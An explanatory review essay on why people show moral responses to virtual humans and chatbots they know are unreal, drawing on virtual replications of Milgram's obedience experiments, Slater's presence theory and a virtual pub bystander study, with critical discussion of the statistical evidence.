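# Why people respond morally to simulated agents they know are not real

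## What counts as a moral response to something known to be unreal

Here, an artificial agent is a virtual human, robot or chatbot that acts and responds without a person controlling it at that moment. A moral response is any feeling, bodily reaction, judgement or action that treats such an agent as able to be wronged or entitled to obedience. People sometimes respond this way while knowing that no person is there.

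In one example, at a University College London laboratory in the summer of 2005, a volunteer sat among large projection screens and read word tests to a woman behind a window. She was unmistakably a computer animation. Whenever she gave a wrong answer or none, the volunteer was supposed to turn up a dial and press a button, which set off an electric buzz and made her react as if in pain. Near the end she fell silent, which called for another shock. The volunteer called "Hello? Hello?" to her, then turned to the experimenter sitting nearby and said, apparently worried, "She's not answering." Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) describe the episode in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* and stress that all their participants knew for certain that neither the woman nor the shocks were real.

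The participants worried when the character stopped talking, although they knew it was an animation and could not have fainted. Simple confusion cannot explain this reaction, because many of them told the researchers afterwards that their own responses had surprised them, and some had needed to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was happening. The puzzle is why a person who can correctly say that nobody is in danger still acts as if somebody might be.

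### Three meanings of "not real"

Someone who says a character is not real may mean that the harm does not happen, that no person is behind the character, or that nothing in the character has experiences. One of these can be true without the others. When an actor plays a death on stage, the harm is pretend, but the actor is a person with ordinary feelings.

Whether a person controls a character is a separate question. Researchers call a character an "avatar" if a person controls it and an "agent" if a computer does. *Virtual Humans in Virtual Reality Mental Health Research* makes this distinction and describes an intermediate arrangement, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden operator supplies behaviour that looks automatic. What people believe about who controls a character can change how they act, even when the character stays the same. In the experiment reported in *Human agency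 beliefs influence behaviour during virtual social interactions*, everyone met the same computer-run character, but the researchers told half the participants that a second participant in another room was controlling it. Those participants took longer to make eye contact and more often tried to guide the character before making it. They also reacted faster when the character guided them, but they were just as quick to follow a plain arrow, so that difference was probably not social.

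Results in the wider literature are less consistent. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* found that believing a person was in control strengthened participants' sense of being with someone in only about half of the studies it covered. Deception may partly explain this. Rubo and Neumann (2025), in *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, note that 19 of the 20 studies in one recent meta-analysis misled participants about who controlled the character. A participant who sees through the deception believes the same thing as the comparison group, which removes the difference the study is meant to test.

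The remaining question is whether anything in the character feels. Psychologists who study how people attribute minds commonly separate agency, the capacity to plan, remember and act, from experience, the capacity to feel pain, fear or pleasure. According to a summary in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), people hold an entity responsible to the extent that they see agency in it, and think it can be harmed to the extent that they see experience in it. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* reports that, in the study that introduced the two dimensions, people's distress at the idea of having to harm a character was more closely related to the experience they saw in it than to the agency.

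The woman in the London laboratory was entirely unreal. No electric current flowed, an actor had recorded her lines, and no one thought the graphics program felt anything. A current chatbot is a less settled case. Its user knows that no human is typing, but prominent AI scientists and companies disagree publicly about whether such systems could ever have something like consciousness, and surveys such as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) now collect the views of researchers and the public on the question. Most people seem doubtful. Before they talked to an AI companion, Banks and Li's participants rated AI in general at 2.3 for experience and 4.2 for agency, on a scale from 1 to 7.

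If it is uncertain whether a chatbot has experiences, it is also uncertain whether users can harm it. A simulated shock hurts nobody, whatever one thinks about machine minds, but an insult typed to a chatbot is a real insult. A user who holds back because the system might feel something is acting on a belief, perhaps a mistaken one. The London volunteer had no such belief, and researchers cannot distinguish the two cases unless they ask participants what they believe.

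### Four levels of measurement

Researchers look for moral responses in people's self-reports, bodily reactions, behavior, and judgments of right and wrong.

Self-report, by questionnaire or interview, is the only direct way to learn how a person experienced something. It is also the measure on which participants can most easily give the answer they think the researcher wants. Rubo and Neumann add that the questions may capture something broader than a social reaction. Their example is Cyberball, a ball-tossing game in which the other players leave the participant out. A standard questionnaire for the game includes an item on frustration, but participants may be frustrated because they have nothing to do, even if they don't care what the animated figures think.

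Bodily measures are harder to fake. Skin conductance, which is how easily a weak electric current passes across the skin, rises when the nervous system prepares the body for action and the sweat glands become more active. Heart rate rises under stress, but also with movement, changes in breathing and demanding tasks that involve no other people. Both measures show that a person is aroused, but not why. To use arousal as evidence of a moral response, an experimenter needs a comparison group that does the same things without facing the victim. Slater and colleagues included such a group, whose members pressed the same button and heard the same buzz but could not see the woman.

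Behavioural responses include refusing to go on, delaying, helping and sharing money. They are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because participants usually have to give something up, but an action can have several causes. Rubo and Neumann point out that experimenters affect what participants do even from out of sight, and even when participants only expect someone to watch a recording later. The volunteer who worried about the silent woman had a live experimenter within arm's reach, and some of the hesitation may have been for the experimenter's benefit.

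Moral judgement is a person's considered view of what is wrong, who is to blame and who deserves protection. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reviews research finding that people tend to see AI systems as more capable of doing wrong than of suffering it. People also routinely exclude AI systems from the beings that deserve moral concern, while still expressing some concern for their welfare. Such judgements show what people endorse on reflection, but are a poor guide to what they will do under pressure.

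The four levels need not agree. Arousal can change within seconds, before the person has had much time to reflect, whereas a judgement draws on what the person believes about machines. Banks and Li describe a similar split, in which people may behave as if a machine has a mind while they are dealing with it but deny that it has one when asked.

The largest comparison so far also found that the difference between how people respond to artificial and human partners depends on the response measured. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial partner or a human partner who performed equally well. People were clearly less generous and helpful towards artificial partners (Hedges' g = −0.65, where g is the difference between group averages in standard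 deviations). They were also less morally engaged with them, a measure covering moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt (g = −0.38). Emotional arousal did not differ significantly (g = −0.09). On these figures, a person could be about as emotionally aroused by an agent as by a human and still do less for it. However, the arousal estimate rests on only six studies and is compatible with a deficit of up to a third of a standard deviation. All the studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about the newest conversational systems.

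### Milgram's obedience experiments

The London study borrowed its design from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 remain the standard case of a moral response that appears at one level but not at another. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 who thought they were taking part in research on memory. Each met a trained accomplice posing as another volunteer, and the two drew lots for the roles of teacher and learner. Milgram had rigged the draw so that the accomplice was always the Learner. Staff strapped the accomplice into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The participant sat at a panel of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and received a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

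The Experimenter, a man in a grey technician's coat, told the participant to give a shock for every wrong answer and to move up one switch each time. The Learner never received a shock, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded once more after 315 volts and then went silent. The Experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the participant balked, the Experimenter worked through four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session ended if the participant still refused after the fourth.

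Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65 percent, went on to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen Yale psychology students, given a full description of the procedure, had predicted on average that 1.2 percent would go that far. Many of those who obeyed were visibly distressed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. One observer saw a businessman press his fist to his forehead and mutter "Oh God, let's stop it" while he carried on to the end. A record of only the shocks he gave would have left out his objection to giving them.

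The 65 percent figure comes from that particular arrangement. Milgram ran 23 conditions, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obedience meant going to the top of the scale. Across these, 323 of 740 participants (43.6 percent) did so. Rates in individual conditions ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40, as the following selection from the paper's counts shows.

| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
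|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the Learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves after giving instructions | 9 of 40 |
| Two Experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |
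| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 |

Researchers disagree about how many of the men believed the shocks were real. Milgram wrote that nearly all of them did, and on average they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 on a 14-point scale. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the historian Gina Perry and three colleagues reanalysed 656 questionnaires from across the experiments. They found that participants who believed the Learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the Experimenter. However, participants filled in the questionnaires after their sessions, when those who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to recall that they had never quite believed in the shocks. The men's distress is weaker evidence of belief than it might seem, because participants in the London experiment showed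 signs of stress over a victim they knew to be an animation.

Even the lever press is a coarse measure. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of 136 session recordings, which found that no fully obedient participant carried out the whole procedure correctly. Their most common lapse was to read the next question aloud over the Learner's screams. The tapes cannot show whether they did this out of callousness, out of panic or to avoid hearing the screams.

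### The agent as victim and the agent as authority

Milgram traced his participants' conflict to two dispositions, one against harming other people and one towards obeying apparently legitimate authorities. An artificial agent can engage either one, depending on whether it plays the Learner or the Experimenter. In the London study, only the Learner was virtual, and the Experimenter was a living man. The results therefore bear on how people treat a virtual victim, but not on whether they would have kept shocking her if a virtual scientist had asked them to.

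Evidence about how people respond to simulated victims cannot stand in for evidence about how they respond to simulated authorities. When Haslam and colleagues sorted Milgram's variations, those on the Experimenter's side predicted obedience about as well as those on the Learner's side, and each made a separate contribution. The two roles are also unreal in different ways. A simulated victim is not harmed, but a person who follows a simulated authority's instruction may hurt someone real. The instruction is real even though no human being holds the office or can answer for the order. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience in the strict sense as complying with a demand that one thinks immoral. Deference is broader and includes any case of following an agent's instruction or adopting its judgement in place of one's own, even when the person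 feels no conflict.

Artificial agents may do better as authorities than as victims, because people more readily credit them with acting than with feeling, and a victim must be able to feel. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since people helped artificial partners less than human ones but relied on them under uncertainty to about the same degree (g = −0.02). However, the same analysis found that people considered artificial partners less competent and less responsible for outcomes, and an authority seems to need both qualities. Relying on a partner in a laboratory task is also very different from hurting someone because the partner said to.

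## How virtual reality makes a scene feel real

Mel Slater, whose team ran the London study, has a general explanation for why its volunteers worried about an animation. He argues that in virtual reality, people's senses give them good evidence that they are somewhere else and that things are happening there. People then respond as if the place and events were real, even though they know they are not. This tendency is called presence. Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, traced it to two illusions with different causes. The place illusion is the sensation of being in the displayed place, and the plausibility illusion is the sensation that the displayed events are really happening. His central claim is that people respond realistically when they have both.

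### The place illusion

In an ordinary room, turning your head changes what you see in a predictable way, and bending down lets you see under the table. These links between movement and perception are called sensorimotor contingencies. A virtual-reality system reproduces them by tracking the position and angle of the user's head and redrawing the scene for each eye from the new viewpoint, either in a headset or in a "Cave", a small room with projection screens for walls. *A Separate Reality*, Slater and colleagues' 2022 update of the account, treats the illusion as a kind of inference. All our lives, surroundings that changed correctly as we moved have been the place we were actually in, so the brain's simplest hypothesis is that this is still true.

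A desktop monitor cannot produce the place illusion in Slater's sense, however good the picture, because the viewer can turn away from the virtual room and see the real one. Readers of novels also report a feeling of "being there", which presence researchers call the book problem. Slater answers that a reader may vividly imagine a fire in a railway station but will not run from it. In virtual reality, by contrast, participants tended to follow a crowd of virtual travellers who suddenly fled through a station.

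The illusion can hold for one person and fail for another in the same system because it depends on what the user does. Someone who stands still may notice nothing wrong, while someone who leans in to inspect an object sees the pixels. A lag in the picture or a collision with a real wall also breaks the illusion, but it should soon return because the conditions that produced it remain.

### The plausibility illusion

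A person can feel present in a place and still find the events there unconvincing. Slater gives three conditions for plausibility. The environment must respond to the participant, as when a character looks back at someone who looks at it. Some events must concern the participant personally without prompting, as when a character turns and smiles at them. And if the scene represents a situation that could happen in real life, it must match what the participant would expect.

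Expectations are the hardest condition for a designer to meet, because they differ from person to person. Doctors who saw virtual patients complained that they could not read the computer on their virtual desk. Participants in a pilot version of a bar scene objected that football fans would never drink in a bar with that decoration. *Inducing and measuring identity levels in professional rugby players* found lower plausibility scores among professionals than among players who hoped to become professional, perhaps because experts notice more errors. Yet people who looked down into a virtual atrium accepted a whale swimming between the buildings without comment, and players of a virtual chess game did not mind that the pieces flew to their squares. Good graphics do not guarantee that a scene will feel real. Slater's team once staged a fire in a virtual bar with the best rendering it had ever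 used and got some of its lowest presence scores, which the researchers blamed on one character's repetitive movements.

A loss of plausibility should also last longer than a loss of place. Once people realise a character is unaware of them, they lose interest and move on. *A Separate Reality* concedes that there is little evidence so far for this difference.

When both illusions hold, people should behave as if the scene were real. Slater's example is a heavy cube that hangs in front of a participant and suddenly drops. Most people would jump back to protect their toes, because every falling object they have met until then was real and moving is the safe response. He extends this reasoning to social behaviour, including the distress of people who give virtual shocks. People keep their usual distance from virtual characters and back away when one comes too close. A learning program that was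 not given this rule learned to use it to steer participants to a chosen spot.

### Owning a virtual body

The 2022 update adds a third illusion, body ownership. A participant who looks down in a headset may see a life-size virtual body in place of their own. If it moves when they move, or if they feel a touch when they see something touch it, they usually come to feel that the body is theirs, though they know it is not. *Body Ownership of Anatomically Implausible Hands in Virtual Reality* found that the illusion extends to body parts no human could have.

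Having a virtual body can affect how people feel. *We Wait* describes a virtual journalism piece about a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, in which participants sat comfortably but saw their virtual body standing in a stress position. They felt discomfort, and anxiety about the interrogation they could hear next door. In several experiments, White participants who had a Black virtual body showed less implicit racial bias afterwards, although bias tended to rise when the scene was unpleasant.

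Slater and his co-authors think copresence, the sense of being with someone else, needs no separate explanation. In their view, it follows whenever the illusions extend to a character, whether a person or a program controls that character. Results are mixed on whether believing a human is in control makes a difference, so they support this view only in part.

### How researchers measure the illusions

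Most researchers measure the sense of being in a virtual environment by asking participants about it. A review of more than 1,200 papers found that 86 percent relied on subjective measures and another 12 percent combined them with objective ones. A typical question is whether the participant had a stronger sense of being in the virtual environment or in the laboratory. Slater has shown that such questions can easily create what they are meant to measure. He asked people how "colourful" their previous day had been, a concept he had made up, and their answers correlated with other things they said about the day.

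Bodily measures avoid this problem but work only in scenes that excite or frighten people, such as the edge of a precipice. They can also mislead, because a person's pulse can quicken when a scene stops making sense. In *Plausibility Illusion in Virtual Environments*, Skarbez (2016) put some participants in a scene full of faults, in which dropped balls floated upwards and the lift jumped instantly between floors. He estimated an 87 percent probability that their heart rates rose.

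Another approach is to count breaks in presence, the moments when the illusion fails. Participants can report these breaks without rating anything, but they may forget to.

The matching method comes from colour science, where a person mixes red, green and blue light until the result looks the same as a target colour, without having to describe either. In *A Psychophysical Experiment Regarding Components of the Plausibility Illusion*, Skarbez, Neyret and colleagues (2017) had 21 people match how real a scene felt. Each participant began in a virtual bar with four features at their highest level. Their virtual body copied their movements, a football at their feet rolled properly, the room looked like a bar, and one of the drinkers stopped to speak to them. They then returned to the bar with most of these features degraded and chose one improvement at a time until it felt as real as it had at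 first. Each feature had three levels, which gave 81 possible versions of the scene.

In Skarbez's dissertation, participants had chosen the fully moving body in 99.4 percent of the 165 matches, and they usually improved it before anything else. They accepted other characters who just idled on the spot in only three matches. But they did not always need those characters to acknowledge them, which fits poorly with Slater's claim that plausibility depends on events that concern the participant. Perhaps a passing drinker's greeting matters less than a plea for help would. A weakness of the method is that participants earned points for getting back to the original sensation, and some may have done so by remembering the settings.

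### The fight in the virtual pub

If presence produces realistic behaviour, people should step in when one virtual character attacks another, and they should be influenced by the same things that influence bystanders in real life. Slater, Rovira and colleagues (2013), in *Bystander Responses to a Violent Incident in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, tested this with 40 men who supported Arsenal, a London football club. Each man entered a Cave that displayed a pub, where a male character approached him and talked about football for about two minutes. For half the men, this character wore an Arsenal shirt and spoke enthusiastically about the club. For the rest, he wore a plain shirt of the same colour and showed no special interest in Arsenal.

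A second character then accused the first of staring at him. He grew steadily more aggressive while his victim tried to placate him. After 140 seconds he began to push the victim violently, and the scene ended. A hidden operator had chosen the victim's lines during the friendly conversation, but the fight followed a script, and neither character reacted to anything the participant said or did. In half the sessions, the victim looked towards the participant five times during the argument. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study counted the participants' interventions on video. Two recordings failed, leaving 38 men.

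| Victim | Looked at participant | Spoken interventions (mean) | Physical interventions (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal supporter | No | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Arsenal supporter | Yes | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Not an Arsenal supporter | No | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Not an Arsenal supporter | Yes | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Men who saw a fellow supporter attacked made an average of 6.5 physical interventions, such as stepping between the two characters, compared with 2.3 for the other men (p = 0.016). They also made more spoken interventions, 5.8 compared with 2.9, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

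Whether the victim looked at the men had no significant effect on how much they intervened, and the averages ran opposite to the expected direction. In the Arsenal group, those who said afterwards that he had looked to them for help had intervened more, but this belief did not depend on whether the program had made him look. The other group showed no link between this belief and intervening. Since the men answered after the fight, some who had intervened may have concluded from their own actions that he must have wanted help.

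Loyalty to a fellow supporter may not fully explain the difference between the groups. In the Arsenal version, the attacker also insulted the participant by abusing the club. Although the Arsenal group did more to help the victim, they apparently did not pity him more. In the interviews, only men from the other group said they had felt sorry for him, and only men from the Arsenal group spoke of anger and frustration.

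About half of the men's comments on the question described their responses as realistic, and nearly a third drew a contrast with real life. One man said that in reality he would have been more scared and probably would not have intervened, so virtual reality may make people look braver than they are. The men's complaints about the scene support Slater's emphasis on plausibility. Nine said the pub was empty and seven said it did not look English, but only five mentioned that the characters' mouths never moved. When the researchers asked what would have made them more likely to intervene, the most common answer was characters who reacted to them.

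Rovira and Slater (2022), in *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, staged the fight again for 45 Arsenal supporters. Every ten seconds the victim looked at the participant, the attacker looked at him, or another drinker called for someone to act. A learning program chose among these cues. When it chose mostly by what had worked before, the estimated chance that a cue would lead to an intervention was 0.70, compared with 0.42 when it chose at random. A look from the victim worked best. Because every participant received cues, the study can compare them with each other but not with a fight that had none. Rovira and Slater also describe an earlier version with three virtual bystanders, in which participants intervened more when the bystanders were not Arsenal supporters. Their explanation is that other supporters would have shared the duty to help, even though they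 too were only animations.

### Does presence explain the behaviour or only name it?

If presence is the tendency to respond as if a scene were real, it cannot also explain why people respond that way. Some arguments in this field are circular in this way. In a pilot study of a virtual rock concert, about half of the 20 participants perceived unpleasant events that nobody had programmed, and some women felt that men in the audience were staring at them. *A Separate Reality* takes their distress as proof of high plausibility, since they would have had no reason to be disturbed without the illusion. This infers plausibility from the response that plausibility is supposed to explain.

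Slater's defence is to treat the equipment, the illusions and the behaviour separately. Engineers can describe a tracking system or a character's programming without mentioning anyone's reaction to it. Changing either should make the illusions more or less likely, and the illusions should in turn change what people do. This account is testable, and some evidence supports it. In one study, virtual patients demanded antibiotics that they probably did not need. The more strongly experienced doctors reported the two illusions, the less likely they were to give in. In an early matching experiment, people trying to recover their sense of place chose different improvements from people trying to recover the sense that events were happening.

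A more direct test gave the account less support. Skarbez took 32 young men through versions of a scene that differed in the quality of the sensory display and in how consistently things behaved, and brought them to the edge of a virtual pit. He found negligible evidence that either factor on its own changed how much the pit raised their heart rates. He also failed to find a measure that reliably distinguished the two illusions. With so few participants, he could easily have missed a modest effect, but the account needs evidence of this kind.

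Latoschik and Wienrich proposed in 2021 that plausibility is a person's assessment of how coherent a scene is, rather than an illusion. Brübach and colleagues tested the idea with virtual cubes that either fell normally or floated. Thirty-nine of 40 participants judged the falling cubes more plausible, but floating cubes had little consistent effect on presence scores. *A Separate Reality* criticises their questionnaire for asking whether objects behaved normally, when the illusion is more like the exclamation "This is really happening!" By the questionnaire's standard, no fantasy world could be plausible. The objection is reasonable, but fit with expectations is also one of Slater's own conditions for plausibility, and an unspoken exclamation is hard to detect except through the behaviour it is meant to explain.

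The account seems better at explaining why people treat a virtual scene as a situation that calls for a response than at explaining which response they will give. In the pub, both groups had the same equipment and described their reactions as equally realistic, but they differed in the victim's allegiance and the insult to it. People's responses also may not match what they would do in real life. De Borst and de Gelder (2015), in *Is it the real deal?*, reviewed research on how people perceive virtual characters and warned against treating these characters as equivalent to humans, since they can evoke different behaviour and brain activity. Slater and colleagues admit that no laboratory could compare the virtual pub fight with a real one, because no ethics committee would allow the real version.

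### What could apply to a chatbot

A chatbot on a phone displays no place, so on Slater's account it cannot produce the place illusion. Whether it can produce plausibility is less clear. *A Separate Reality* allows that someone could fully accept a character on an ordinary screen without feeling that they share its surroundings, and compares this to a video call. But the other person on a video call is real, which weakens the comparison. Skarbez gives a better example, the text adventure, a computer game in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. The game's events refer to the player and respond to what the player types, so they could seem to be happening without the player feeling present there. Skarbez argues this from the definitions and did not test it.

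None of these experiments used a text or voice chatbot, so applying the account to chatbots is an inference. A chatbot meets the first condition for plausibility better than the characters in the pub fight did, because it replies to whatever the user says. It meets the second if it brings up something personal that the user did not ask about. Whether it meets the third depends on what the user expects. Someone who expects a program may not be bothered by mistakes typical of programs.

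In the closest experiment, Skarbez had 32 medical students interview a virtual patient while a hidden operator again chose its lines. For some students, the patient ignored certain questions or gave the same answer twice. Most measures showed no difference between the groups, with only weak evidence that these students moved their heads more and felt less strongly that the patient was watching them. However, unlike a text chatbot, the patient had a visible face.

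Unlike the fight in the pub, a conversation with a chatbot really takes place, so the illusion would also have to be something else, such as a sense that someone is hurt, pleased or entitled to insist. Skarbez's participants tried to match a different sensation.

If this account of virtual reality also applies to chatbots, they should cause few of the reactions that depend on sharing a space, such as backing away. They could still prompt apologies, reassurance or compliance, which need only a conversation. Some of these responses may not require presence, since people follow social rules even with computers that show no virtual place or face.

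## The virtual obedience experiments

In the London obedience study, participants hurt a virtual character themselves, rather than watching one character hurt another as in the virtual pub. They could end it at any moment by refusing to press the button. Slater and colleagues wanted to know whether people would show stress or even walk out. Some did both, but the study was small, and the two groups it compared differed in more than one way.

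### What the London volunteers did

The volunteers were staff and students of the university. The researchers told them that a virtual character, the Learner, had memorised pairs of words and that they were testing whether discomfort would motivate her to remember them better. This makes little sense for a computer program, but nobody questioned it. Each volunteer read out a cue word and four possible partners for the Learner to choose from. A full session contained 20 shocks.

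Twenty-three volunteers saw and heard the Learner throughout. She showed growing discomfort, protested that she had "never agreed to this" and, at the eleventh question, shouted for the experiment to stop. The Experimenter reminded the volunteer that failing to answer counted as a wrong answer, and the Learner replied angrily, "Don't listen to him". All 23 gave the next shock immediately. At the 28th question she only stared at the volunteer, and after the shock that followed she slumped forward as if she had fainted.

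The other 11 saw her for a few seconds during introductions. A partition then closed, and her answers appeared as text on the screen. She fell silent at the same questions as in the other condition, but she never complained.

The Experimenter put much less pressure on volunteers than Milgram's had. When they asked him what to do, he said it would be best for the experiment if they continued, but told them twice in the same reply that they could stop whenever they wanted.

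| Measure | Saw and heard the Learner (23) | Text only (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Wanted to stop | 12 | 1 |
| Repeated the question when she was silent (28th question) | 8 | 0 |
| Median wait before the shock, 28th question | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Median wait before the shock, 29th question | 13 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Rise in mean heart rate, from rest to the end | 7.8 beats per minute | 1.0 beats per minute |

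Three of the six participants who stopped early refused only the last shock, after the Learner had apparently lost consciousness. The other three left after 18, 16 and 9 shocks.

### How strong the evidence is

Early stopping is the most striking of these results, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Suppose six of the 34 people would have stopped in either condition. The chance that all six would be in the group of 23 is C(23,6)/C(34,6), or about 0.075. A two-sided Fisher exact test also counts splits in the other direction that are at least as improbable, and gives p ≈ 0.15. A difference this large could easily come from who happened to be in each condition, especially since the researchers describe the assignment as "arbitrary", not random.

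The researchers also excluded four people from the analysis. One misunderstood the task, one gave a false age, and one knew Milgram's work so well that she had decided beforehand to leave early. The fourth, in the group that saw the Learner, stopped after only five shocks. Including that person would bring withdrawals to 7 of 24 in that group, against 0 of 11 in the other, and lower p to about 0.07, so the exclusion weakened the researchers' own case. They also report that only about five of the hundreds of people in their earlier virtual-reality studies had withdrawn, all because of simulator sickness. Six withdrawals from a group of 23 is unusual in comparison, although the earlier studies had not asked anyone to cause pain.

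The groups differed more clearly on whether they had wanted to stop. Twelve of 23 participants in one group had, compared with 1 of 11 in the other (p ≈ 0.024 on the same test), and all of them said it was because they felt bad about what was happening. But five of the 12 said they knew Milgram's study well, and may have known which answer reflected better on them. Slater and colleagues found no significant effect of this knowledge (p = 0.22), but a sample of 34 could detect only a large effect.

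The two groups differed most clearly in how long they waited. When the Learner did not answer the 28th question, people who could see her waited between 8 and 78 seconds before announcing that she was wrong, while the text group waited between 4 and 13 (p = 0.0004). Eight people who could see her read the question out again, which nobody in the text group did (p ≈ 0.03). Slater and colleagues take this as reluctance to give the shock. A more mundane explanation is that the visible Learner sometimes paused and looked around, as if thinking, before she answered. People who had seen this had a reason to wait for a late reply, and those who repeated the question may only have suspected that she missed it. Either way they treated her as a partner in conversation, but the wait is a moral response only if they were trying to spare her. At least two volunteers did try to help her, and admitted afterwards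 that they had stressed the correct answers while reading them out.

Skin conductance gives the best evidence among the bodily measures. The two groups hardly differed at the early shocks, when the Learner showed little distress, but differed more at the later ones. An accidental difference between the groups would not explain that timing. The group that saw the Learner also had more brief surges in conductance just before and during the shocks (p = 0.012), adjusted for each person's rate at rest.

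The heart-rate result is less secure. Both groups ended the session at almost the same rate, 78.0 and 78.7 beats per minute. The group that saw the Learner had started lower, at 70.2 compared with 77.7, so the evidence rests entirely on how much the rates rose. The rise was significant in only one group, but this does not establish that the two rises differed, particularly when one group had only 11 members. The same problem affects a questionnaire on which people rated signs of stress such as trembling and sweating. The median score rose from 7.6 to 14.8 among those who saw the Learner and from 12.1 to 17.4 among those who did not. Only the first increase was significant, although the second was not much smaller.

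So the evidence that people responded to the virtual woman rests more on their waits, skin conductance and wish to stop than on the six who left. None of these measures shows whether people were concerned for her or only wanted relief from an unpleasant scene. A later brain-imaging version of the experiment examined that question.

### Seeing the victim or hearing her object

In the London experiment, one group saw the Learner, heard her voice and listened to her protests, while the text group did none of these. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing a victim from the effect of hearing her ask to be let go. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a Learner who protested in text, or one whom participants could hear but not see.

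The text Learner answered questions, sometimes wrongly, and then stopped answering, which gave participants nothing to feel sorry about. The result therefore doesn't show that people feel little for a chatbot or any other character they know only through text.

The researchers briefly piloted the opposite combination with only three people, using a Learner who was visible but showed no discomfort and did not object. One participant thought he could see her suffering, although nobody had programmed it, and said he felt uncomfortable about continuing. Seeing the victim may be enough to make some people uncomfortable, but this is a single case.

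Milgram's own data suggest that participants stopped in response to the Learner's protest more than his pain. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* combined data from eight of his conditions and found that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, where the Learner first asked to be released. Conditions with less obedience overall had more people stopping at that point and at no other, and the Learner's mounting expressions of pain were not associated with more disobedience. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, reports that 79 percent of those who continued past 150 volts went on to the end. Unlike a louder groan, a request to be released means that a participant who continues is holding the Learner against his will.

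The London volunteers did not follow this pattern. Nobody left when the Learner first shouted for the experiment to stop, and half of those who did leave waited until she seemed unconscious. The Experimenter spoke immediately after her shout, which may have kept people from leaving at that point.

Two further experiments, reported in Dambrun and Vatiné's *Reopening the study of extreme social behaviors* (2010), used immersive video instead of computer animation and either hid the victim or showed him. People obeyed more when they could not see him, and with a hidden victim obedience was about as high as in Milgram's studies. This is evidence that seeing the victim reduces obedience, provided that the hidden victim protested as much as the visible one. Participants also reported less anxiety and distress when the victim was North African than when he shared their origin, so the victim's group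 affected their responses, as the football shirt did in the pub experiment.

In *Empathic Humans Punishing an Emotional Virtual Agent*, Wächter, Kuhnert and Ragni (2017) used a character who did not protest. Twenty-four students helped a male character on a monitor practise repeating strings of digits. After each answer they chose freely among three strengths of reward and three of electric shock. For half of the students, the character's face showed pain or pleasure, while for the rest it stayed neutral. In both conditions he made fitting noises, such as "Au". Students who saw the expressive face rated the character as more emotional and more alive, but they punished him about as much as the others did and did not hesitate longer. With 12 students in each condition, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Students who scored higher on a general empathy questionnaire gave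 less severe feedback (r = −0.44) and felt worse about punishing him.

Based on this evidence, a plea to stop probably has an effect of its own, and a pained expression without a plea may have little effect. But the plea came from a human actor in Milgram's laboratory, and none of these experiments compared a text-only character with a visible character that used the same words.

### Helping the Learner while giving the shocks

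Two volunteers in the earlier experiment had stressed the right answers, which suggested a way to measure concern in people who kept obeying. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, recorded 40 male students as they read the words aloud to a virtual male student in a university sweatshirt. The script was close to the earlier one, with 20 possible shocks, protests that began around the eleventh question and a faint near the end. The Experimenter was again a real person. If a participant hesitated, she said "Please continue", and if he still resisted, she asked whether he wanted to quit.

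For each set of words, the researchers compared the loudness of the correct answer with the average of the other four words. They measured loudness in decibels, where an increase of three means about twice the acoustic power. The correct answer appeared in capital letters, which people may read more loudly whether or not they want to help the Learner. The researchers therefore added 20 control participants, who read the same words in the same virtual room with no Learner and no shocks.

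The controls read the correct word 3.9 decibels louder than the rest, even though there was nobody to help, so only emphasis beyond that level counts as evidence of helping in the main experiment. Before the session, the researchers had asked half of the 40 students to write about what was good about science and what they had in common with scientists, and the other half to write about being a student in London. The science group's emphasis exceeded the controls' by 3.3 decibels, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.4 to 6.2. The student group's emphasis exceeded the controls' by 1.9 decibels, but the interval ran from −1.0 to 4.7, which includes zero.

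Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues conclude that people were trying to save the Learner from shocks. The controls do not quite establish this, because they had neither a victim nor a listener. People might speak more expressively to a character who is waiting for the words than to an empty room. A Learner who received no shocks for his mistakes would have been a better comparison. It is also unclear whether the participants were aware of what they were doing. Microsoft's *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*, a popular account of the study, calls the louder readings cheating, "even if unconsciously".

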